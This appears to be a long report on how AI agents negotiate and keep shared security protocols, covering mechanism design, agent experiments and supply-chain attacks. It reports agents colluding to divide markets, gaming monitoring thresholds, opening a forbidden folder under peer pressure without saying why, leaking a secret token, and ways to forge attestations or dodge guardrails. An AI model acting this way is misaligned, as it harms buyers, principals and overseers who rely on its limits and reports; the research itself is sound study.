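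The group does best if only the publisher makes an effort, and it stops when another unit of effort would save the five agents a total of less than 10. Each agent's expected loss is then 2. A publisher outside the agreement would consider only its own losses and stop when they had fallen to 10. But if one user leaves, the publisher still works for the other four, so the leaver's expected loss rises only from 2 to 2.5.

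| Agent | Total cost inside | Total cost after leaving | Most it would pay to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 41.1 (effort 39.1, loss 2) | 33.0 (effort 23.0, loss 10) | Nothing; it needs to receive 8.1 |
| Each of four users | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The agreement would reduce the group's total cost from 73 to 49, but the four users will pay at most 2 in total and the publisher needs at least 8.1, which leaves a shortfall of 6.1. Each user gains 8 from the agreement but would keep almost all of that gain if it left. With these loss functions, every such group of three or more has a shortfall, and the shortfall grows with the size of the group.

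Naghizadeh and Liu find the same problem in large enough weakest-link groups. They also compare two existing mechanisms. A version of the Clarke mechanism keeps all members willing to stay but can run a deficit. The Externality mechanism, in which members propose both efforts and prices, always balances its budget, but some members may prefer to leave.

The result rules out a scheme that works for every group, but some groups can still meet all three conditions. The five agents can do so at a price of 100 if their values are known. The main difficulty is knowing in advance which kind of group one has, and membership may change. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, reach a similar result for public goods in general when members pay in line with how much they value the good. In the families of preferences they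 study, the favourable cases become rarer as the group grows and eventually disappear.

They also show that an agent's decision to join depends largely on what it expects to happen if it refuses. If it expects enough others to refuse too, it will join because it fears getting nothing. A contract that takes effect only if all five principals sign might create this fear. But if four sign and would still gain by going ahead without the fifth, the fifth has little reason to believe that they will abandon the contract.

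Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a similar result for private trade in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each know only how much they themselves value an item, no mechanism can in general complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy and keep both willing to take part. Their result depends on private information, whereas Naghizadeh and Liu's holds even without it.

### What it costs to get around the result

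A group can still get agents to take part if it makes staying out less attractive, brings in outside money or makes joining compulsory. In some of Naghizadeh and Liu's simulations, agents were willing to join a scheme with a balanced budget if leaving would have forced them to protect themselves.

The most direct way to do this is to exclude non-members from the protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* notes that whether people can be excluded from a good, such as a radio broadcast, depends partly on technology. A registry could offer reviewed releases only to members. At a price of 50, the review would then be funded. D and E would leave, and A, B and C would each pay 16.7, less than the review is worth to any of them. At a price of 100, equal shares would still collapse, because the unravelling didn't depend on free-riding.

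Excluding D wastes some of the benefit, because the review is worth 5 to D and serving it would cost nothing extra. Exclusion can also make members less safe. If the registry hides its warnings from outsiders, more outsiders will install malicious releases and may pass the harm on to members. Members would then also have to reject software from outsiders. Kunreuther and Heal suggest a similar rule for airlines, whose association could require members to refuse transferred bags from any airline that doesn't screen them. For agents, such a rule would give whoever controls membership a lot of power over publishers.

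Full exclusion may not be necessary. *Collective Upkeep* (Madsen and Shmaya, 2024) studies groups whose members contribute work instead of money, as agents would if they took turns reviewing releases. Giving the work to the members who can do it most easily would be most efficient, but some of them might then leave or misreport how hard the work is for them. The proposed design uses up to two membership tiers, with fuller access for members who do more work. Members in the lower tier would still get less protection than the group could provide.

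Insurance could reward precautions through lower premiums. In the two-agent game, an insurer that covers only one agent, and expects the other to be unprotected, saves 10 if its client takes the precaution, so it won't offer a discount large enough to cover the cost of 15. Kunreuther and Heal argue that a single insurer for both agents could require the precaution from both and reduce each premium by 20. That insurer would have little competition, and it would need to check what its clients' agents install, since insured clients have less reason to be careful. Principals could also decline the policy, as they could the protocol.

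Under a liability rule, a careless agent's principal would pay for the harm to others. In the two-agent game, going unprotected beside a protected agent would then cost 70 instead of 20, so investing would be the better choice. Varian finds that the right rule depends on the type of danger. When security depends on total effort, the agent that can reduce the risk most cheaply should be liable for the others' losses. In the weakest link case, full compensation would leave victims with no reason to be careful, although everyone's care is necessary. He recommends that only those who fall below a set standard of care pay. An agreed security protocol could serve as that standard.

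Liability is hard to apply because someone must find out who let the attacker in. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. Provenance records might make tracing easier for software, but attackers can delete or forge other evidence. The owner of a wiped test machine may also have no money to pay damages.

A sponsor could subsidize the precaution and leave every agent free to refuse. In the two-agent game, a payment of 6 would make the precaution worth buying even if the other agent is unprotected, and once one agent has bought it, the other will follow. The sponsor could do better by promising the 6 only to an agent that invests while the other doesn't. Both agents would then invest, and the sponsor would pay nothing. This works only because, once one agent has invested, investing costs the other 15 and not investing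 costs it 20. In harder cases the sponsor has to pay the full subsidy, such as the 45 units a month that the Clarke mechanism without equal shares would need. A sponsor may also want something in return, such as the right to choose the auditor.

The last option is compulsion. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) raises the question of whether security policies should be mandatory, because free-riding makes voluntary participation so hard to secure. Kunreuther and Heal consider regulation justified when "all invest" and "none invests" are both stable and everyone prefers the first, since a rule then harms nobody. In the five-agent example, a rule would harm D and E. If the registry charged every user 20 units a month, as it could if its users had no alternative, D and E would lose 15 and 20 while the others would gain 55. The registry could spare D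 and E by charging A, B and C according to what the review is worth to each of them, but it would have to get those values from the agents themselves, which would then have a reason to understate them.

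## Do language-model agents respond to mechanisms as the theory assumes?

Under the Clarke mechanism, agent A does best by honestly reporting what the review is worth to it. This helps the group only if A knows what the review is worth, realises that honesty is its best strategy, and acts on that. The theory assumes all three. A language model might instead repeat a number from its instructions, give one that sounds fair, or change its answer when someone rephrases the question.

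Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have started to check this, mostly with simple games in which the best strategy is known.

### Do agents bid what an item is worth to them?

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested an auction from the same family as the Clarke mechanism. Three agents bid for one item without seeing each other's bids. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 40, 65 and 90 units to the three agents. The third should bid 90, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bid 60, it could lose an item it could have had for 65. If it bid more than 90, it might have to pay more than the item is worth to it.

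Two models each took part in 30 auctions, and the item always went to the agent that valued it most. The winner bid exactly its true value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically hold for the models that use it.

The smaller model's wrong bids look more like imprecision than an attempt to cheat. They were less than one unit too low on average, and they gained the model nothing, since any bid above 65 would have won at the same price. Llama 4 Scout's perfect record is ambiguous, because a model that merely repeats the number in its prompt would bid the same. An auction in which winners pay their own bids could distinguish strategic bidding from repetition, since a strategic agent would then bid less than 90, but the study didn't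 include one.

Imprecise reports could still change a close decision. The five agents' net values for the review add up to 20. If A understated its value by 15 and B by 10, the group would reject a worthwhile review, even though neither had tried to manipulate the result.

The auction was part of a larger framework for two common standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A). A2A lets one agent find another, delegate work to it and negotiate with it. Both standards specify how messages travel but don't ensure that a negotiation ends in a good deal. Albayaydh and Zhao add formal negotiation rules and a program that checks each message before delivering it. In an auction, for example, the program keeps bids secret until bidding closes and checks each one against a code the bidder submitted earlier, so nobody can change a bid afterwards. The program can't detect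 a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message.

### Which agents pay for a public good?

An agent can report its interests honestly and still free-ride on others' contributions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members. With all seven in one pool, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing.

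The agents also chose between two groups in each round. In one, members could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away from them. The other group had no rewards or punishments. In the table, an agent is free-riding if it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
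| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

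The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the others, and all of them contributed less than the people in an earlier experiment, who averaged 18.3 tokens. But reasoning itself may not be the cause, because o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so they may share something else in their training.

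Higher contributions didn't always leave agents better off. If nobody had contributed or punished anyone, each agent would have ended a round with 40 tokens. Agents running o3-mini at high effort ended with 37, although their contributions alone should have raised the average to about 47.5. Punishments probably account for most of the difference. A security protocol that lets members fine one another could likewise do its members more harm than good.

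Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o nearly always joined the group with sanctions, where they handed out rewards and hardly ever punished. GPT-4o mini joined it less often and punished about once for every two rewards. It isn't clear whether the sanctions raised these models' contributions, because the agents chose their own groups and cooperative models may have preferred that one. The prompts didn't tell agents to collect as many tokens as possible, so an agent that gave away 18 tokens wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

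*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared institutions more directly, using six models and four games. In its public-goods game, each of three players could keep one unit or contribute it. A contribution grew to 1.5 units, which the three shared equally, so the contributor got back only 0.5. When agents played once without special rules, none of the models cooperated in any of the games, whether or not they used extended reasoning. The models were newer than those in the 2025 study, and their instructions also seem to have given them selfish goals, so either could explain the difference in results.

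The researchers then changed the rules in four ways:

- Under *repetition*, agents played the same partners again and could respond to what they had done before.
- Under *reputation*, agents met new partners but could see their past behaviour.
- Under *mediation*, an agent could let a program with a published plan decide for it. Such a program might contribute for all three agents if all three delegated, and otherwise contribute for nobody.
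- Under a *contract*, agents could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

For example, a contract could require any player who doesn't contribute to pay 0.3 units to each of the other two. That player would gain 0.5 by keeping their unit but lose 0.6 in payments, so contributing is better whatever the others do.

In theory, all four changes can make cooperation an equilibrium. In practice, contracts and mediation worked best among capable models, while cooperation from repetition fell sharply when partners changed. Repetition may therefore help less in a public registry, where an agent may never meet most of the others twice. The theory can be used to find which outcomes could be stable, but not to predict which of them a given group of models will reach.

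Still, the agents mostly explained their choices by self-interest, which is consistent with the theory, though their stated reasons may not be the real ones. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, and this increased cooperation under the four mechanisms. If principals keep replacing agents that perform poorly, these mechanisms might outlast an agent's natural generosity.

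### When does a written rule change behaviour?

All of these mechanisms change what an agent gains from its choices. An easier approach would be to put the rule in every agent's instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market. Two agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products, and a product's price fell as the firms made more of it. By concentrating on different products, the firms could avoid competing and earn more at the buyers' expense.

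The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first condition had no rule against collusion. In the second, the agents' prompts forbade it. In the third, a program checked for signs that the firms had divided the market and responded with warnings, then fines, and in the worst cases a temporary suspension. The fines started at 35 percent of a round's profit and could rise to 100 percent. Firms could also earn back their good standing.

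| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Public rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93), though with 15 runs in each condition this could be chance.

The penalties worked roughly as economic theory predicts. Collusion isn't profitable if the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least as large as the gain. If collusion earns an extra 100 units a round and the program catches it half the time, the penalty has to be at least 200 units. Agents that calculated this correctly would rarely have needed punishing, but the program issued 427 fines and acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. The agents may have needed to be fined before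 they changed their behaviour, or may sometimes have found collusion profitable despite the fines.

The fines may not account for the whole effect, because agents in the third condition also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to improve it. The researchers also measured collusion by market concentration and how far each firm specialised, two of the signals the program checked, so part of the effect may come from agents learning to keep those numbers low. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

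In another experiment, written rules had a large effect without fines. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) put six agents on a small grid, where two teams gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the game removed the agent that had delivered the least. All six ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

The same model also searched for better rules by revising many short "constitutions" over 30 rounds and keeping those that produced the most stable societies. The researchers defined stability as 0.5 times the share of work completed, plus 0.3 times the share of agents that survived, minus 0.2 times the level of conflict. The highest possible score was 0.6, because the game always removed at least four of the six agents.

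| Written rules | Stability score |
|---|---|
| Sabotage the other team, hoard resources and protect yourself | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 |
| Rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 |
| Best rules found by the search | 0.556 |

The best constitution's first instruction was to immediately deliver any materials the team needed. Under this constitution, agents spent 0.9 percent of their actions on messages and other social activity, compared with 62.2 percent for agents given a general instruction to be helpful. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 is not entirely fair, because the model's prompt described the game but didn't mention the stability score, which the search used to select rules.

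The delivery rule probably worked better than the ban on collusion because it was specific and served the agents' own interests. An agent that delivered materials promptly was less likely to be the next one removed, while a firm that obeyed the ban gave up profit. If so, a written seven-day wait should work for B, which wants seven days anyway, but may have little effect on E.

### Answers that depend on the question

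A mechanism can't rely on honest reports if an agent's answer depends on how the question is asked. In the letter-naming experiment, for example, agents reacted differently when the experimenters swapped two letters that paid the same.

Albayaydh and Zhao also kept the payoffs fixed while changing how agents communicated in a bargaining test. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent valued one good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, but they preferred different goods. The best deal gave each agent all of its preferred good, worth 200 to each. An equal split of both goods was worth 150 to each, or 75 percent as much.

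| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with message checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The table shows the average share of the possible value that agents obtained when they reached a deal. Llama 4 Scout obtained a noticeably larger share with a fixed format, although the goods were worth the same. The format may have helped it negotiate rather than changed its preferences, so this is only indirect evidence that its preferences are unstable. Neither experiment covered security.

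Such effects could change a vote even if every agent answers sincerely. Suppose agent C says 5 days when asked for the shortest safe waiting period, but 2 days when asked for the longest acceptable delay. Even if the other four agents' answers stay the same, the median rule could set the wait at 5 days in the first case and 2 in the second. Whoever writes the question could influence the result almost as much as someone who controls which proposals go to a vote.

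The group could agree on several versions of the question beforehand and check whether each agent answers them consistently. If an agent doesn't, its principal should set the number. This problem is less likely if the principal has already written "3 days" in the agent's instructions.

### When agents share a model

Strategyproof mechanisms only stop an agent from gaining by lying alone. If two agents run on the same model, a habit from training may change both reports at once. For example, if A and B both overstate their net values for the review by 13, A avoids the Clarke tax of 12, just as it would if they had secretly agreed to do so.

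Shared mistakes may be more dangerous than shared exaggeration. Suppose each of three auditors misses 10 percent of malicious releases. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same release only 0.1 percent of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, all three will miss it 10 percent of the time. If they act like copies half the time and independently the other half, the rate is about 5 percent, which is only half the rate for a single auditor.

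*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a partial check on coordinated voting. Each agent would rank all the proposals, and a program would flag groups whose rankings were suspiciously similar. But agents on the same model might rank proposals alike without coordinating, so the program could flag them wrongly. Ruan and Zhang also recommend using models from several providers, because a single compromised model could otherwise affect voters and checkers at once.

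In the simulated market, pairs running on the same model didn't seem to collude more than mixed pairs, which is somewhat reassuring about deliberate collusion. Without any rules, same-model pairs had an average collusion score of 2.98, compared with 3.22 for mixed pairs, so using different models didn't prevent collusion. But this was a game between two firms, and it didn't test whether copies of a model overlook the same security flaws.

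### Agreements at someone else's expense

Cooperation helped everyone involved in the public-goods games, but in the market it helped the firms and hurt the buyers. The same tools can support both kinds of cooperation, since a contract that makes agents pay for a shared review could also make a firm pay its rivals if it competes with them.

The five agents could similarly harm outsiders, for example by making publishers pay to prepare every release for review. If the protocol gives the five agents a net benefit of 20 units but costs publishers 30, it does more harm than good. The Clarke mechanism would still approve it, because it counts only the participating agents' reports. Publishers would need a vote, a payment or protection from an outside authority.

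Agents can also harm their own principals by agreeing too readily. In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining test, agents reached a deal in more than 90 percent of free conversations, but under an equal split each principal would have lost 50 of a possible 200 units. A principal who heard only that the negotiation had succeeded wouldn't know about the loss. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may encourage such deals, though they didn't test this.

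### Should agents make the rules themselves?

Agents and their principals know things that an operator doesn't, such as how much a delay would cost them. The operator also has its own interests. Ruan and Zhang add that no single company has authority over agents with many owners. They cite Elinor Ostrom's experiments with people who shared a limited resource. Groups achieved 37 percent of the possible benefit when they couldn't communicate, and 97 to 100 percent when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. Ostrom also found that people followed rules more often when they had helped make them.

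AgentCity would give agents a similar role in proposing rules for particular tasks, debating them and voting. A program would turn the winning proposal into a smart contract, which is code that runs automatically on a blockchain. People would settle disputes, and the owner of a misbehaving agent could lose a deposit. The agents could set budgets and deadlines, but only people could change the voting procedure or how the system judges agents' performance.

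This work was still almost entirely a design when Ruan and Zhang described it in April 2026. Small pilots with five agents and simulated contracts suggested that the planned experiment was feasible. The main experiment, with 200 agents, was still in progress, so there were no results from it yet to test its 23 predictions about matters such as productivity and compliance.

Even if those predictions come true, they may not show that agents more willingly follow rules they pass themselves. The planned comparison replaces rules in prompts with rules that agents pass and software enforces, so either change could explain the result. A fairer test would add a group in which an operator imposes the same rules with the same enforcement.

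The case for outside rules is strongest when agents would benefit from having none. Colluding firms have little reason to vote for penalties on collusion, and in the market experiment, only the condition with outside penalties greatly reduced collusion. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, argues for basic rules that bind every agent, are hard to change and have an enforcer separate from the agents. In a building, a control system could block a forbidden command. A registry could similarly withhold a new release until the waiting period ends.

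Ghoroghi presents a research agenda, not an experiment, and acknowledges that the enforcing system can make mistakes, so someone would need to audit it and hear appeals. An operator could also write basic rules that favour its own business, so outside enforcement doesn't remove the problem of self-serving proposals.

AgentCity's design combines the two approaches by leaving the basic rules to people. For the five agents, the registry could guarantee one vote per principal and protect publishers from unfair costs. The agents could then decide how to share the cost of the review and how long to wait, and the registry could enforce that waiting period.

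### Has anyone tested a security negotiation?

These experiments tested how agents bid, contribute, produce and divide goods. None had agents negotiate a security protocol. NomicLaw came closer in form, because its agents wrote and voted on rules, but they had no stake in what the rules contained.

Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a harder group negotiation, in which three agents with private costs had six rounds to agree on how to divide five tasks. Only one of 24 attempts succeeded. The researchers suspect that the strict format, and possibly the small model's limited ability, caused many of the failures, so the result is weak evidence about how stronger models would perform.

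Researchers could test this directly by giving five agents the private values from the registry example and letting them draft a protocol, choose an auditor and decide whether to join. One principal could own an auditing company, to test whether the other agents notice a self-serving term. The researchers could repeat the negotiation with different wording, with all the agents running on the same model, and with a waiting period that the registry imposes. They would need to measure what principals and publishers gained or lost, because the agents could agree every time on a protocol that benefits neither group.

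## What keeps agents to a protocol after they have agreed?

Suppose the five agents agree on a three-day wait and an outside review, and all five principals sign. A month later D has a deadline, and a release published that morning would solve its problem. Whether D waits the three days will depend partly on whether anyone could find out if it didn't.

The registry can enforce some terms by itself. If it withholds new releases for three days, D can't get one from it early, just as new agents on Moltbook couldn't exceed their first-day limits. But the registry can't detect what D installs from a code repository, or whether a reviewer read a release before approving it. The members need some kind of evidence that those duties were met.

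### What the evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with the publisher's key released exactly this file | Whether a thief had the key, whether the code is safe, whether anyone reviewed it with care |
| Provenance record | Which build service made the file, and from which source code | Whether the source is harmful, or an attacker interfered with the build |
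| Public transparency log | The entry is visible to everyone, and nobody can quietly remove it | Whether the entry is correct, and whether anyone has looked at it |
| Reproducible build | The file matches its source code | Whether the source code is safe |
| Attestation of running software | A particular program ran on protected hardware | What the agent did outside that program |

An attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, showed that malicious software can have valid provenance. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines levels of assurance for software builds, the attackers submitted a code change that ran inside TanStack's trusted build system. The change left malicious files in a cache that later builds reuse. The next release build loaded these files, which copied a temporary access token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious releases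 of 42 packages. Each release had a valid provenance record with the right source repository and build process, so an agent that required provenance would have accepted it.

SLSA argues that a level 3 build platform, which strictly isolates builds from each other, would have blocked this attack. npm's provenance reaches only level 2. A simpler check would also have helped. The build runs that published the malicious releases had ended in failure, so an alert for releases published by failed runs could have gone off within minutes.

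Isolation wouldn't have helped in June, when an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attacker added malicious code without code review, then used Red Hat's normal build process to publish at least 32 packages with valid provenance. The newest version of SLSA can also record whether a change went through the required review, which would expose a missing review but wouldn't show whether reviewers had checked the change carefully.

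Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build *reproducible* if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the file bit for bit. Several parties can then rebuild a release independently and treat any difference as suspect. A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would have differed from the malicious ones. Rebuilding presumably would not have revealed a difference in the Red Hat case, because the rebuild would have used the attacker's code.

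The developers of the Go programming language had to remove ten sources of variation to make their tools reproducible, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), and an outside developer has since rebuilt more than 2,672 versions of those tools without finding a mismatch. Reproducible builds add little for most skills, because nobody has to build them and comparing hashes is enough.

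Public logs help expose violations only if somebody reads them. Browsers commonly reject a website certificate unless it appears in at least two public logs, so that the owner of an address can spot certificates it never asked for. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a Croatian issuer, Fina, made twelve unrequested certificates for one of Cloudflare's own services between February 2024 and August 2025. All twelve were in the logs, and Cloudflare sells a service that watches these logs for its customers, but it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, from outsiders. Its system didn't send alerts for numerical addresses, and the company had so many certificates that it hadn't turned on alerts for all its names.

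Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. It has since filtered out alerts about certificates it manages itself (Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* explains the change). The security blog Unmitigated Risk suggests shorter certificate lifetimes as another remedy. Some issuers limit certificates for IP addresses to ten days or less. Under such a limit, the bad certificates would have expired within days even if no one had noticed them. An audit approval for a skill could expire in the same way.

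### Proving what is running

None of this shows what an agent is running now. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identity while running a compromised model. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can help. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes its code and signs the hash. Another agent can then compare the signed hash with the hash of the program it expects.

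In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenClaw agents. They put a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's replies, into the protected area and kept the agent's own design secret. Each signed statement also covered the reply. The researchers altered the guardrail's code ten times and the statement and the reply a hundred times each, and verification caught every change. The protection made guardrail checks and replies take 25 to 38 percent longer, and the computer cost 18.5 times as much per hour.

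The proof shows only that the guardrail ran. In the researchers' tests, a content-safety guardrail caught 54 percent of unsafe examples, and because its code has to be public, a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. An agent could also evade a security protocol by running an attested waiting-period check on one machine and installing a release published that morning on another.

A broader design, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions just before the agent runs, and blocks it from starting if anything differs. So far the design exists as a simulation. It doesn't check the computer the agent runs on, and if a request later reaches agents in other organisations, it doesn't repeat the check for them.

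Attestation is also weakest against the owner of the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract a signing key and forge attestations for programs that had no protection. The attack requires physical access, which an outside hacker rarely has, but a principal that wants to cheat on a protocol may have the server in its own office. Members could accept attestations only from machines in a data centre whose operator they trust.

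### How large a penalty has to be

Evidence deters a breach only if something follows from it. Suppose each member owes review work that costs it 20 units a month, and the others catch a member that skips it 25 percent of the time. As with the fines for collusion, the chance of detection p multiplied by the penalty F has to be at least the gain g, or

pF ≥ g.

Here the penalty F has to be at least 20/0.25 = 80 units, four times what the member saves. This assumes the member keeps the 20 units when the others catch it. If it has to do the work after all once caught, it gains only in the 75 percent of cases that nobody notices, and a penalty of 60 units is enough.

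Penalties have to be larger if the group sometimes fines honest members by mistake. Suppose this happens 5 percent of the time. Skipping the work then raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to be 100 units. An honest member loses an average of 5 units a month to wrongful fines. If C pays an equal share, this loss cancels everything it gains from the review, so it would no longer have a reason to join.

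A penalty also can't exceed what the group can collect. If the group can collect only the 50-unit deposit that D's principal put down, the chance of detection has to rise to 40 percent. That requires more inspections, which somebody has to pay for.

The condition assumes that a member calculates whether breaking the protocol is worth the penalty. In the simulated market, language-model agents often incurred fines anyway, so a group should expect to collect some penalties even when it has set them correctly.

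### When the future is enough

Members can also stay honest because they want the agreement to continue. Suppose the others notice every breach and exclude the offender for good. Let b be the member's net benefit from the agreement each month, and let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next month compared with this one. A breach gains g now and costs δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

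g ≤ δb/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + b).

If each agent owes an equal share of 20 units a month, C gains 5 from a review it values at 25, and it will comply if δ is at least 20/25 = 0.8. A gains 32 a month, so a δ of 0.38 is enough. The threat can't work on an agent with no reason to join, such as D, which loses 15 a month.

If the others notice a breach only 25 percent of the time, the expected future loss falls to a quarter, and C's threshold rises to 0.94. The threat of exclusion must also be believable, which requires that the registry can keep the review's benefits from an excluded member and that the remaining members are willing to cover its 20 units.

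Short lives make the condition harder to meet because δ includes the chance of still being a member next month. If C gives next month a weight of 0.95 but has only an 80 percent chance of being there, δ is 0.76, and C does better by cheating now. Resets cause a different problem, because an agent that forgets its last visit can't avoid a partner that cheated it unless someone keeps a record for it. Both problems shrink if the record and the penalties attach to the principal, which will usually outlast any one of its agents.

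The threat of exclusion weakens most when agents can easily get new identities. If joining required only a week-old GitHub account, as publishing on ClawHub does, C could skip its work, be excluded, and rejoin with a new account a week later. It would save 20 units and lose about 1, or nothing if it had a spare account ready.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when anyone can start again under a new name. A group then has to treat newcomers with suspicion, for example by making them pay a deposit or accept worse terms for a while, because otherwise members could escape a bad reputation by changing names. Honest newcomers face the same treatment.

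The alternative is to make identities harder to get. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a central provider registers people, and only a registered person can register an agent. An outside identity service confirms that each user is human. Every agent's identifier links it to its owner and device, so a group could hold an owner responsible for all of their agents. The design assumes that nobody steals an owner's credentials and that the provider follows its own rules. It also doesn't stop a company from registering agents through several employees, or an attacker from building up a long clean record and then exploiting it, as the skills.sh thieves did.

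### Promises that depend on other promises

Two agents might each be willing to keep a promise if the other does, but unwilling to go first. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) offers a solution for players that are programs and can read each other's code.

In the prisoner's dilemma where two agents can each buy a precaution for 25 units, both would ordinarily decline, and each would face an expected cost of 60. But suppose each agent must submit a program to decide for it, and both submit this one: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, buy the precaution. Otherwise don't."

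The two programs' texts match, so both agents buy. If one agent submits a different program, the other's program doesn't buy, and the first agent's cost is at least 60 instead of 25. Neither agent gains by changing its program, even though they meet only once and nobody imposes a fine. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each agent at least what it could guarantee for itself.

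Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space would end the cooperation. A program could instead simulate the other program, but if both do this, the simulation never ends. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this by having each program occasionally cooperate without running a simulation, which eventually stops the loop.

A language model's decisions come from billions of numbers, and nobody can yet find a rule such as "wait three days if the others do" by reading them. Its answers can vary from run to run, and they depend on private instructions and what it has recently read. Even a readable program would prove little unless the other agents knew it was the one running, which again depends on attestation and its limits.

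Models can write such programs, though. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games by submitting code that their opponents could read. The models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs.

For a security protocol, it would be better to attest a small separate program that controls what an agent may install than to attest the model. Each of the five agents could run the same program, which would enforce the wait as long as the others' attested hashes match. Requiring all five to match would be unwise, because an attacker who altered one agent's program would release the other four from the wait. Requiring four of five would tolerate one altered program, but it would also let one agent cheat.

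### Following the others out

The discussion of incentives above assumes that agents break a rule because they gain from it, but they may also break it because others have. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a 2026 experiment at the security company Check Point. An agent on a finance team had to write a report, but the file it needed was in a folder it was forbidden to open. To obey, it had to say that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers.

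In the main test, the agent's teammates first promised to respect the rule. Some later announced that they had reconsidered and opened the folder, without giving a reason or suggesting that the agent do the same. The agent opened the folder in 44 percent of runs when no teammates reversed, 74 percent when four did, and 98 percent when eight did.

Direct urging made the agent break the rule less often. In a separate series, it broke the rule 33 percent of the time without any pressure. The rate was 11 percent when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9 percent when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17 percent when one asked for a favour in return for earlier help. A single silent reversal raised the rate to 48 percent.

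Check Point sells software that restricts what agents can do, and the article recommends that software. The experiment used one unnamed model, and the researchers tuned the scenario so that the agent would start undecided, when it would be easiest to influence. The agent may also have had good reason to follow its teammates, since people who change their minds often know something new. In the few cases where it explained itself, it cited an unverified message that the restriction had ended.

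The agent never mentioned its teammates in any of more than 400 violations. The coding agents that gave away a secret token in AE Studio's test did admit it when asked. An agent's own account may therefore show what it did but not why, so an investigator would need a record of every message the agent had read beforehand.

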